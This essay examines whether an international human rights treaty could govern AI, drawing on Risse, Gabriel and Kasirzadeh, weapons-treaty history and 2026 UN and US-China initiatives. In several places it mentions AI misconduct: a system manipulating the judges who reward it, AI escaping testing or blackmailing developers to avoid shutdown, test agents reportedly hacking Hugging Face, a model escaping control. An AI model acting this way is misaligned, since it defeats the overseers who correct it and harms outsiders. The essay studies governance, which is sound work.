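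### Whether the design needs a moral argument

Bajgar and Horenovsky say they make no particular moral argument for human rights. Like Sunstein, they think the parties need to agree only on results, and they observe that practically every country protects life, physical integrity and property to some extent. They call this an overlapping consensus, but their evidence fits a modus vivendi equally well, because a government may protect these things out of self-interest, as when a dictator punishes theft only because disorder threatens his rule. A modus vivendi would still be enough to get a convention signed.

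Bajgar and Horenovsky accept that judges draw on ethical theories and common-sense morality, for example when deciding whether doctors may disconnect a patient from life support. A machine that predicts these decisions is therefore predicting the moral views of whichever judges the parties have appointed. The outcome can also depend on which body decides. The European Court of Human Rights and the UN Human Rights Committee reached opposite conclusions about the French veil ban, and predicting both perfectly would not have settled which one to follow.

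They also want negative rights to override an AI system's other goals. A utilitarian will ask why a system should not violate one person's right if that would save many people. They reply that most "acceptable" ethical theories would not recommend a future with extensive violations of human rights. This is a brief moral argument, and it depends on which theories count as acceptable.

Finally, they recommend that when courts in different countries might rule differently, an AI system should avoid anything that any of them might condemn. This works for a delivery robot, which can always slow down, but not for a system that moderates posts on a social network. If someone posts a cartoon that mocks a prophet, one court may hold that leaving it up violates the rights of believers, and another that removing it violates the artist's freedom of expression. The system has no cautious option, so its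 designers have to decide which right matters more.

### Whether authoritarian governments would agree

On the prospects for agreement, Bajgar and Horenovsky write that "No one wants dangerous AI autonomously violating human rights in their streets", and they apply this to undemocratic governments too. The claim is convincing for accidents, because no ruler gains when a robot runs over a pedestrian or a trading program empties people's bank accounts.

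However, the claim depends on the word "autonomously". Governments would order many of the violations that people fear from AI, such as using face recognition to track their critics. Bajgar and Horenovsky limit their proposal to civilian uses, excluding military and other security systems, so it might not cover a police surveillance network. An authoritarian government would find such a convention easier to sign, but only because it would leave out the conduct the government most wanted to continue.

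Civilian systems raise the same difficulty. Suppose a company's chatbot deletes any message about a massacre because national law forbids people to discuss it. The government has a good reason not to sign the convention if it protects free expression, but if it doesn't, the chatbot complies with it. Bajgar and Horenovsky would begin with rights that criminal law already protects nearly everywhere, and they recognise that negotiators may weaken the list. The most likely agreement is therefore close to Ignatieff's minimum of protection against physical attack, with property added. That would still be worth having, since deaths are the harm that most people want rules on AI to prevent.

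### Who holds rights

Risse doubts that lawmakers can use human rights to avoid philosophical disagreement. He does not discuss Bajgar and Horenovsky, but his argument applies to them. He argues that human rights presuppose contested answers about what harm means, what grounds dignity and who holds rights. He says these questions are in "structural stalemate", meaning that philosophers know the main positions and the best arguments for each, several positions remain reasonable, and sharper definitions do not settle the disagreement.

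Bajgar and Horenovsky could answer that an adjudicator makes agreement on dignity unnecessary, because everyone can accept a ruling without accepting a theory of dignity. This is a fair answer for cases that resemble earlier ones, since a court that has decided hundreds of cases about injured pedestrians can deal with one who was hit by a robot. It is much weaker if the claimant is itself an AI system, because the judge has no earlier cases to follow and needs some theory of who can hold rights.

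Theories of human rights disagree more about AI systems than about adult human beings. Griffin and Gewirth base rights on agency, so a system that formed and pursued its own aims might qualify even if it felt nothing. If rights protect interests, the main question is probably whether things can go well or badly for the system, for instance because it can suffer. Someone who thinks that human beings have rights because God made them in his image would presumably exclude machines. Governments can adopt a treaty that protects only human beings without resolving this dispute, but in doing so they side with those who would exclude machines.

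Bajgar and Horenovsky say they use the word "human" only because present agreement extends no further, and that states could later add animals or digital minds. But consensus is a poor test of who deserves protection, because those left out have no say in it. Risse thinks treating a conscious AI system as mere property would be a moral catastrophe. He also sees a danger in treating a system as conscious when it is not. A company might refuse to let inspectors test a model by claiming the tests would harm it, and so escape regulation that protects people.

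Even with an agreed theory, a court might not know how to rule. A developer can copy an AI system perfectly, pause it, merge it with another or run a million copies at once. If the system had a right to life and the developer deleted all the copies but one, a judge would have to decide whether the developer had killed 999,999 victims or none. Risse argues that concepts such as "person" developed around beings with one body and one continuous life, so they may not fit AI systems.

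He proposes rules that governments can correct. He recommends that lawmakers admit their uncertainty, set dates on which rules expire or come up for review, and require continuing audits. In the meantime, they should assign clear duties to the companies that develop, deploy and operate AI systems, so that nobody can escape blame by saying the AI decided. For decisions with grave and irreversible stakes, such as imprisonment or the use of lethal force, he would treat rights as firm limits rather than as one consideration among many. On the status of AI systems, he suggests avoiding design choices that would be gratuitously cruel if the systems could suffer, while giving priority to people unless strong evidence supports a competing claim.

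This advice is sensible and partly agrees with Bajgar and Horenovsky, who would let states amend the convention and adjudicators revise their earlier judgments. Unlike them, Risse warns against treating human rights as a finished algorithm that produces an answer at the press of a button. A trained classifier that labels conduct as permitted or forbidden comes close to this, although its developers could retrain it.

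Letting lawmakers revise a rule reduces the harm from a mistaken assumption about the good, though revision comes too late for anyone who has already died. Lawmakers still have to make some assumption, because the rule favours one side until they change it. If negotiations fail, a ban that lapses after five years unless states renew it favours developers, while one that continues until states repeal it favours people who fear the technology.

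### Whether negative rights are a neutral choice

In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the instrument secret for more than three generations to protect their business, and it came into general use only after a Flemish surgeon published a similar design in 1723. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, use the story to ask who is entitled to an invention's benefits. The Chamberlens interfered with nobody, so they would not have broken a law that protected only negative rights. The same would be true of a company that reserved an AI-designed medicine for its richest customers.

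Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from technologies as important as advanced AI may become. They base this claim partly on human rights. The Universal Declaration includes a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits, which Latin American delegates championed as a condition of economic development. They think a basic need can override an owner's exclusive control of a technology when that technology is the only way, or the best feasible way, to meet the need.

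They concede that AI is not yet necessary for securing most people's rights, that it is unclear how far the duty falls on companies as well as states, and that the claim ends once people's basic needs are met. So they add four arguments that do not depend on human rights: that developers could do great good at relatively little cost; that it is unfair for people's prospects to depend on where they were born; that inventors draw on knowledge that countless others produced; and that the rules of the world economy are unjust. They reject only a moral right to keep all the benefits. They accept that inventors may deserve a larger return, and they do not conclude that everyone is owed the same.

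Bajgar and Horenovsky leave positive rights out for practical reasons. Requiring every AI system to provide health care would make no sense, and they regard the state as the natural bearer of such duties. They offer their list as a minimum that governments can add to. This answer works well for machines, but less well for the companies and states that would also have duties under a convention.

Giving negative rights priority causes a further problem. Bajgar and Horenovsky include property among the protected rights and say that negative rights should normally prevail when they conflict with other rules. If a government ordered a company to share its AI-designed medicine during an epidemic, the company could cite a right in the convention, but the patients could not. Property is a qualified right, so the company might still lose. But it would start with an advantage because of what the list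 includes, and people who think that going without medicine is as bad as losing property could reasonably object. A list of only negative rights is easier to agree on, but it is not neutral on this question.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, take the opposite approach in *Positive Alignment* and build directly on the good. They think AI safety work has concentrated on preventing harm, much as psychology once concentrated on mental illness, and that a system can obey every prohibition while flattering its users and wasting their time. They want AI systems to stay safe and also support human flourishing, which they take to include health, meaning, character and close relationships.

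They know that such systems could become paternalistic, so they want flourishing to be "user-authored". Each person or community would decide what the system should help them become. A monk could ask for help keeping a vow of silence, and a salesman could ask for help talking to strangers. They also favour many centres of oversight, whereas Bajgar and Horenovsky want a system of courts and commissions that produces a single authoritative answer.

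Letting users choose avoids imposing one account of flourishing, but it gives autonomy the same special place it has in Griffin's theory. It also leaves open who the user is. If a religious community wants an AI tutor that strengthens its children's faith and a fifteen-year-old wants one that helps her question it, somebody has to decide whose account of flourishing the tutor will follow. A binding treaty could not leave every such question to users, because some would choose goals that endangered other people. Laukkonen and colleagues accept this, since they present their proposal as an addition to safety rules. A short list of prohibitions could therefore coexist with a variety of freely chosen goals, and the disagreement about the good would then mostly concern what goes on the list.

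### What machine predictions of judgments would need

Bajgar and Horenovsky expect AI systems to learn what rights require from court decisions, statutes, human feedback and large collections of text. The best available evidence about how language models handle conflicts over rights is *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* by Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026). They used one model to write 144 short scenarios in which a government restricts a right in Articles 4 to 27 of the Universal Declaration. For each of the 24 articles, the scenarios covered a mild and a severe restriction, each set in normal times, during civil unrest and after a natural disaster. They translated the scenarios into seven more languages, for a total of 1,152, and tested eleven models on them. Scores ran from 1, for strongly rejecting the restriction, to 5, for strongly endorsing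 it.

The models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on civil and political ones. They also accepted severe restrictions more readily after a natural disaster than during civil unrest. Their scores were higher in Chinese and Hindi than in English or Spanish. The difference between languages was most extreme for GPT-3.5, an old model, which averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi on the same scenarios.

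Some of the difference between languages may come from the translations, which Samway and colleagues produced by machine. In one of their published examples, a hurricane leaves much of a country without power, meaning electricity, but the Chinese version uses a word for political power or authority. This could well affect whether emergency measures seem justified. They checked the translations by translating them back into English and found that the meaning had mostly survived, but this method can miss this kind of error because the Chinese word also translates as "power".

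Instructions had a larger effect. Samway and colleagues told the models to answer as staunch defenders of either individual rights or government authority. Gemma 3, a Google model, had one of the lowest scores without instructions but came close to 5 when told to defend the government. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, changed much less. Models also often took a different position when they wrote a paragraph than when they had to pick a number.

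For comparison, four graduate students in computer science rated 20 of the English scenarios. Pairs of students gave exactly the same score only 21 per cent of the time, and one student strongly endorsed eight of the restrictions while another strongly endorsed none. This disagreement may be the comparison's most useful result. None of the eleven models differed significantly from the students when picking a number, but nine did in their written answers, mostly by accepting more restrictions. Four students of one subject cannot represent human opinion, and Samway and colleagues call the comparison exploratory.

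The study provides only indirect evidence about the proposal to predict an adjudicator's rulings. Samway and colleagues measured which restrictions the models endorsed, and a model could endorse a restriction while correctly predicting that a court would strike it down. They queried the models between June and October 2025, and newer models may be more consistent. A proper test would give a model the facts of cases that a court had not yet decided, in several languages, and compare its predictions with the rulings. Bajgar and Horenovsky acknowledge that critics faulted an early attempt to predict Strasbourg judgments for using documents the Court released together with its decisions.

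Still, the results show what could go wrong. If a model's prediction changed with the language of the file, a Hindi speaker might have less protection than a Spanish speaker under the same convention. If an instruction could change the prediction, a company could tell its system both to respect rights and to defer to the government. The system would then apply the company's ranking of goods while appearing to apply the court's.

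Accurate predictions would not make the law neutral either. They would reproduce the adjudicator's view of which interests matter, including any bias in its past decisions, and extend that view to situations no judge had considered. Bajgar and Horenovsky also warn that a capable system rewarded for favourable judgments has an incentive to manipulate the judges, which they regard as one of the main unsolved problems. They suggest letting later, better-equipped adjudicators reopen old cases, although a system might try to influence those adjudicators as well.

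### A treaty cap on training large models

Suppose a treaty forbids training an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computing power, because its drafters fear that larger models could help terrorists make a plague or escape human control. A university laboratory and a company want to train a larger model to look for new drugs. They challenge the cap before an international court, which applies the proportionality test.

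The laboratory can cite the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, in which states undertake to respect the freedom that scientific research requires. The company has a weaker claim. Neither UN Covenant protects property, so the company would have to rely on a regional treaty such as the first protocol to the European Convention, which allows states to control how people use property in the general interest. The company would also keep its computers under the cap. The court would probably find that the cap restricts both rights, but that it restricts research more seriously. The requirement of a legal basis would be easy to meet, since a developer can look up the limit and calculate whether a planned model exceeds it.

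Every party could accept the aim of preventing mass death, which does not depend on any particular view of the good life. If the treaty's stated aim were instead to preserve a distinctively human way of life, it would resemble France's aim of "living together", and people who welcome a closer union with machines would have reason to object.

The cap would not reduce the danger if developers found ways to make smaller models equally dangerous, or if the most reckless laboratories were in countries outside the treaty. These are questions of fact, though experts disagree about them.

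The laboratory would then propose milder measures, such as licensing developers who pass safety tests and guard their models against theft. The treaty's defenders might answer that the tests would miss some dangerous models. If the tests caught 95 per cent of them, the judges would have to decide how much of the remaining risk people should accept for the sake of research. A shared laboratory that could exceed the cap under supervision might satisfy both sides. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh make a related suggestion for technologies with dangerous uses, to restrict the knowledge but give people the benefits through products and services.

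If no compromise works, the court has to balance the two sides, and Alexy's formula makes its choices visible. Suppose the judges score the interference with research as moderate, or 2, and the importance of preventing a catastrophe as serious, or 4. They treat the two principles as equally important in general. The interference is certain, so its evidence scores 1. Alexy's scale gives ½ to evidence that is plausible and ¼ to evidence that is merely not evidently false. If the judges find the danger plausible, then

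W = (2 × 1 × 1) ÷ (4 × 1 × ½) = 1

and they should leave the decision to the lawmakers who adopted the cap. If they score the evidence of danger at ¼, *W* rises to 2 and the laboratory wins. If they consider the danger well established, *W* falls to ½ and the cap stands. The result therefore depends heavily on a judgement about evidence, which people with opposed views of the good could in principle make in the same way.

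The result also depends on whose interests the judges count. Patients might die waiting for drugs the laboratory hopes to find. If only negative rights matter, the patients have no claim, because the cap takes nothing from them that they already had. If they have a right to benefit from science, the judges might raise the interference score from 2 to 4. That would double *W*, unless the judges also decided that the benefits were no more certain than the danger and halved the score for the evidence of benefits too. On the other side, someone who counts all future generations would say 4 is far too low for extinction, but the scale gives extinction the same score as any other serious harm.

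The judges could not leave the cap to each state, as the European Court of Human Rights left the veil ban to France. They would have to decide for everyone how much danger is tolerable and whether to take the patients into account. This would require them to rank some goods above others, though they would not need a view about God or the best way to live. A government that ranked those goods differently would have to obey a judgment it thought mistaken.

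## Whether states can be bound without shared values

Rawls would expect a government that does not share the law's values to obey only while obedience suited it. In *Political Liberalism*, his example of a modus vivendi is a treaty between two states with conflicting aims, each of which keeps the terms only because it gains nothing by breaking them. Foster (2018), in *Legitimacy and Stability in the Era of Globalization*, extends this worry about stability to human rights institutions. She argues that people demand moral reasons from anyone who has power over them, so an institution that cannot give widely acceptable reasons may become unstable.

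In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), John Gray argued that people with incompatible values should aim for a modus vivendi instead of looking for principles they all accept. For treaties, this means relying on inspection, reciprocity and fear. Rawls saw some value in this approach too. He thought liberal peoples could keep some nuclear weapons to deter aggressive states. He also thought a truce might grow into toleration on principle, as it did between Catholics and Protestants who had first tolerated each other out of exhaustion.

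### When self-interest is enough

Game theorists have a simple account of when self-interest can sustain an agreement. Suppose two governments promise not to build a weapon. Each year a government gets a benefit *R* if both comply, *T* if it secretly cheats while the other complies, and *P* once the treaty has collapsed and both are building. *T* is larger than *R*, and *R* is larger than *P*. Let *d* be how much the government values next year compared with this one, and *n* the number of years before the other side discovers the cheating and retaliates. Complying pays if

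dⁿ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P)

Suppose a government gets a payoff of 5 each year it cheats undetected while the other side complies, 3 when both comply and 1 when both cheat, and that each side stops complying for good once it catches the other cheating. A government that values next year at 90 per cent of this one will then comply if it expects to be caught within six years, but will cheat if it can hide for seven. Neither government needs a moral reason to comply. Inspectors encourage compliance by detecting cheating sooner.

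Rawls's worry fits the same formula. A government that complied last year may cheat this year because a new technology has raised *T* or a new leader cares less about the future. The formula also holds only if the victim can still retaliate after discovering the cheating. If a secret AI project gave one country a decisive military lead, its government would have little to fear from discovery.

### Two weapons treaties

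The Chemical Weapons Convention comes close to a bargain of this kind. Its members declare their stocks and factories, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons check the declarations and watch the destruction. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, although none did so in the first 25 years. Members may not sell certain chemicals to countries outside the treaty, so countries with chemical industries had a commercial reason to join. By July 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, about 72,000 tonnes, most of which had belonged to Russia and the United States, which did not trust each other.

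Syria shows that fear can bring a state into a treaty without making it fully comply. Its government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine after Syria joined. The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but only the UN Security Council could impose heavier collective penalties, and Russia, Syria's ally, could veto them.

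In the preamble of the *Biological Weapons Convention* (1972), the parties declared that using such weapons would be "repugnant to the conscience of mankind", but they created no inspectorate. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme in 1992. Negotiators spent years drafting a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would expose military and commercial secrets without catching cheats.

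The comparison favours inspections over appeals to conscience, but the two cases differ in other ways. Chemical weapons are easier to inspect because an arsenal takes tonnes of material and large factories, whereas a laboratory can grow a dangerous microbe from a tiny sample. Governments may also have given up both kinds of weapon partly because they were not very useful. The United States already had nuclear weapons when President Nixon ended its biological weapons programme in 1969.

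Conscience may still have some effect. In *I don't think AI is capable of destroying humanity by itself* (Balasyan, 2026), Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, says that powerful technologies have always brought humanitarian concerns and taboos to the fore. He cites the Martens clause, a principle in the law of war that humanity and public conscience still protect people in cases no treaty covers. The Soviet lie about the meat suggests that a taboo existed and that breaking it openly would have been damaging, though the taboo influenced what Soviet officials admitted more than what they built.

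### Leaving a human rights court

Reciprocity is much less effective at enforcing human rights. If France tortures its own prisoners, Germany gains nothing by torturing German prisoners in return. The European Convention therefore relies on a court, supervision by other governments, and whatever each country would lose by leaving.

Russia accepted the Court's jurisdiction in 1998 and for some years changed its law in response. It stopped executing people when it joined the Council of Europe, and in 2010 it passed a law to compensate people for unpaid court awards after the Court found the problem widespread. But in 2015 Russia allowed its Constitutional Court to block judgments from Strasbourg, and two years later that court ruled that the country need not pay almost 1.9 billion euros to shareholders of the oil company Yukos. In March 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia announced that it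 was leaving the Council of Europe, which expelled it the next day. Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention that September.

Rawls could describe Russia's participation in the European Convention on Human Rights as a modus vivendi that ended when Russia's interests changed. But the governments had described themselves in the Convention as like-minded, and this declaration of shared values did not prevent the break. Loyalty to the system does not guarantee obedience either. The United Kingdom helped to write the Convention, yet it resisted a 2005 judgment on prisoners' votes for twelve years before making small changes that satisfied the other governments.

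Governments have left rights courts for different reasons. Greece's military rulers withdrew from the European Convention in 1969, when they faced findings of torture, and a civilian government rejoined in 1974. Trinidad and Tobago left the American Convention on Human Rights in the late 1990s because international appeals were delaying executions. That was closer to a dispute about values, since the government believed executing murderers was right.

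A government can usually leave a weapons treaty by giving a few months' notice and stating that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has no exit clause. When North Korea tried to withdraw in 1997, the Human Rights Committee replied that the Covenant did not allow it. North Korea remains a party, but its membership has done very little for North Koreans.

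### Whether human rights treaties change conduct

In a 2002 study of 166 countries, the legal scholar Oona Hathaway found that ratifying a human rights treaty often made no measurable difference, and that some countries that ratified had worse records than she would otherwise have expected. One explanation is that governments receive praise for ratifying, which relieves the pressure on them to reform.

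Human rights treaties may look less effective than they are partly because of how abuses are measured. The political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that monitors had become stricter, looking harder for abuses and counting more acts as torture. A country could therefore receive the same score for decades while its police became less brutal. After he corrected for this, countries that had ratified the Convention against Torture tended to show more respect for people's physical safety than countries that had not.

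The effect also depends on a country's domestic politics. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), the political scientist Beth Simmons found the largest benefits in countries that were partly democratic or becoming so. Citizens there still had rights to win and could use courts and campaigns to win them. People in a stable democracy gain less from a treaty, and people in a harsh dictatorship can hardly use one. Yonatan Lupu reported in 2013 that joining the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights improved respect for freedom of speech, assembly and religion, but not for the right to be free from torture and killing. He thought judges could enforce those freedoms more easily because violations such as banning a newspaper leave better evidence than a beating in a cell.

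The most direct evidence on shared values comes from Laurence Helfer and Erik Voeten's 2014 study of how European countries changed their laws on gay and transgender people after judgments from the European Court of Human Rights. A judgment against one country made other countries more likely to change their own laws. The effect was especially large where the public was least accepting, provided that national courts could apply the Court's precedents or the government was not firmly opposed. So a right can become law where most people do not share the values behind it, but judges or ministers must be willing to act on it.

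None of these studies can fully separate a treaty's effect from what the government already planned to do, since governments choose whether to ratify. Together, they suggest that human rights treaties work mainly by giving people inside a country something to use against their own government. A safety treaty could instead draw on pressure from foreign governments, which have their own reasons to enforce the rules if a reckless laboratory in one country endangers everyone.

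### What governments have agreed about AI

Several international initiatives on AI can be tested by asking whether they name rights, define intolerable harm and can be enforced.

| Initiative | Rights | Intolerable harm | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe's AI convention | Relies on existing human rights duties and adds principles such as autonomy and privacy | Not defined | National remedies and oversight, with reports to the other parties |
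| UN Global Dialogue | A subject of discussion | Not defined | None |
| Volker Türk's "red lines" | Life, food, privacy, health and security, among others | Left to states | Independent verification, if states agree |
| US–China dialogue | None in the announced terms | "Incidents", without a definition | A channel for notifying the other side |
| António Guterres's framework | To be negotiated | To be negotiated | Independent oversight, if states agree |

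The Council of Europe's 2024 convention is the only treaty in the table. Its principles include "human dignity and individual autonomy", and so include the value on which Griffin built his theory. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the convention enters into force about three months after five ratifications, three of them by Council of Europe members. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member. By mid-June, Canada, Japan, Israel, Iceland and Georgia had signed but not ratified, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database.

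The exemptions matter more than the pace of ratification. Under Article 3, governments need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although they must still respect international human rights law. National defence falls outside the convention altogether. A party that used AI to track suspected extremists could therefore avoid the convention's rules on AI but not its existing duty to respect privacy. The article also exempts research on systems not yet in use, unless tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Much of the danger from advanced models could arise at that stage. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face. The convention might cover a test that harms outsiders like this, but a regulator would prefer to have rules in place before the test began. Governments may either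 apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or address the risks through other measures.

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every member state, met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN plans a second meeting in New York in May 2027. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (2026), Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, who campaign for regulation, see a growing convergence around human rights in this and other UN work. Gill, speaking to Balasyan, described the more modest aim of sharing experience and developing a common vocabulary. A common vocabulary would be useful, but it is the easiest kind of agreement to reach. Gill thinks that most of the necessary law already exists and that states might later add binding duties in particular areas.

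In *HRC63*, his speech on 7 September as the UN's human rights chief, Türk (2026) asked the countries that host AI or supply its components to unite around "agreed red lines". He did not list them, but he came closest to drawing one when he said that AI is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off. According to The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI*, a week later he named rights at risk and said that AI safety means protecting "people, communities, institutions and future generations". Governments could probably agree about blackmail, but protecting future generations would bring back the dispute over how much people who do not yet exist should count.

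Türk, the UN rights chief, can write to companies and criticise governments, but he cannot make either obey. According to *UN rights chief warns AI could pose existential threat* (Farge, 2026), he won his second term in July despite opposition from Russia and the United States, and the Trump administration had disengaged from the Human Rights Council the year before.

The United States and China have used less moral language with each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements from late September. The White House called the new talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The texts are otherwise almost identical, and both promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The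 two governments evidently did not need to agree on a name for the technology to agree to talk about it.

The US and China said more in November but put little of it in writing. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the channel would carry rapid warnings of serious incidents and that the countries meant to share methods for testing new models. He also warned that their interests would not always coincide, according to Report's *The US and China are creating a direct communication channel on artificial intelligence* (2026). He later said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. The promise also has no means of verification, so it resembles the biological weapons treaty more than the chemical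 one.

Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, made the broadest proposal at a summit in Barbados on 23 November. He asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, "within the next year", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The summit's closing call was only for states to "begin discussions", as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports. The framework would include common approaches to testing, minimum standards of transparency and independent evaluation of the most advanced models. Guterres hoped for assessments that countries could compare, rather than identical rules everywhere, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

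This approach requires little agreement about values, but the two most important countries, the United States and China, showed no sign of joining. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from either. Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026) reports that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared in September that AI must stay under human control, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. By late November 2026, no agreement in force bound both the United States and China to a limit on how powerful an AI model they could build.

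### Risse's trilemma

Risse's *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights* offers an explanation for this weakness that does not depend on disagreement about the good. Risse argues that regulation serves human rights only if the regulator has three things: *governance reach*, the practical ability to make and enforce rules for the main developers; *technological power*, meaning that much of the advanced AI industry lies within its jurisdiction; and a *rights commitment* that limits both the state and the market. He thinks China, the United States and the European Union each have at most two of these.

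China has a large AI industry and detailed laws that it can enforce. But "national security" and "social stability" override its data protection laws, and Risse says these terms mean Communist Party control in practice. The police have also used AI to monitor and detain Uyghurs. The United States has the leading AI companies but no comprehensive federal privacy law, and in January 2025 Trump cancelled an order that had required developers to share safety test results with the government. The EU is the most committed to rights, but companies elsewhere build most of the models it regulates. It can threaten to exclude these companies from its market, but this influences the products they sell there more than how they train their models.

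Risse says this is a political condition, not a logical impossibility, since any of the three could acquire what it lacks. He is too optimistic in adding that all three have ratified the human rights framework. China has signed but not ratified the civil and political Covenant, the United States has done the same with the economic and social one, and the EU itself is a party to neither, though its member states are. His argument also concerns single jurisdictions. Several governments could in principle combine their strengths in a treaty, with the United States and China supplying control over the developers and Europe pressing for rights. But each would have to accept the element it has so far resisted.

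A treaty meant only to prevent mass death might not need all three. The United States and China have most of the technology, and if they wanted to stop dangerous AI training runs, they could enforce a limit on their own companies whether or not they shared Europe's commitment to rights. But Risse warns that effective regulation without such a commitment can serve repression. A government with the power to inspect every large computer for dangerous models could also use that power to find its critics' files.

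The commitments he considers achievable cover both safety and rights. They are compulsory reporting of serious AI failures, as in aviation, a ban on exporting AI for mass surveillance, and a ban on letting machines alone decide to kill. Reporting looks easiest, since the US–China channel is already a step toward it. Under the export ban, China would have to give up a trade that it does not regard as wrong.

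### Separating safety from rights

Past cases give some support to negotiating a narrow safety treaty separately from a rights-based order. Enemies destroyed their chemical weapons under inspection without agreeing about free speech, and the United States and China began to discuss AI incidents while Washington was at odds with the UN's human rights chief. Requiring a shared view of rights first would probably have prevented both. But the AI initiatives so far require very little. In 1996 the political scientist George Downs and two colleagues pointed out that governments often comply with treaties because the treaties require only what they would have done anyway. That may be true of a promise to warn a rival about an escaped AI system. A limit on AI training would be a much harder test of whether states can be bound without shared values.

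Inspecting AI would also be harder than inspecting chemicals. Gill told Balasyan that AI is software and lacks the physical substance of nuclear weapons. Inspectors could find a large data centre, but a finished model can be copied to another country in hours. The treaty's members might therefore need other kinds of pressure. President Macron of France suggested making market access conditional on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, a declaration he said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. Such a condition resembles the trade rule in the chemical weapons treaty, and it can influence a company that has no interest in the principles.

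Even a narrow treaty would require its members to make some judgements about the good, starting with what to report. Suppose a Chinese AI model escapes its developer's control and begins publishing news that Beijing censors. Beijing might call this a grave incident, while many Americans would worry about the escape but welcome the news. The two governments could avoid the argument by reporting every loss of control, whatever the model did next. If they reported only serious harm, they would have to agree on whether publishing the news was harmful.

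The term "human control" raises a similar problem. A dictator who personally directs an AI police force exercises human control, and so does an officer who approves a thousand targets a day without reading about them. The treaty's members could accept both cases, but the treaty would then protect people from machines and not from those who command them. Members would also have to weigh the risks of AI against the medicines lost by restricting it, as a court reviewing a training cap would.

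Even if negotiators leave rights out of a safety treaty, national and regional courts may still enforce them. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled measures that froze the assets of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the UN Security Council had listed as a suspected supporter of terrorism. The EU had adopted the measures to carry out the Council's binding decision, but the court ruled that Kadi had been unable to see or answer the evidence against him. A European company whose computers an AI inspectorate wanted to seize could make a similar argument. Its government would then have to give it a fair hearing or risk breaking the treaty.
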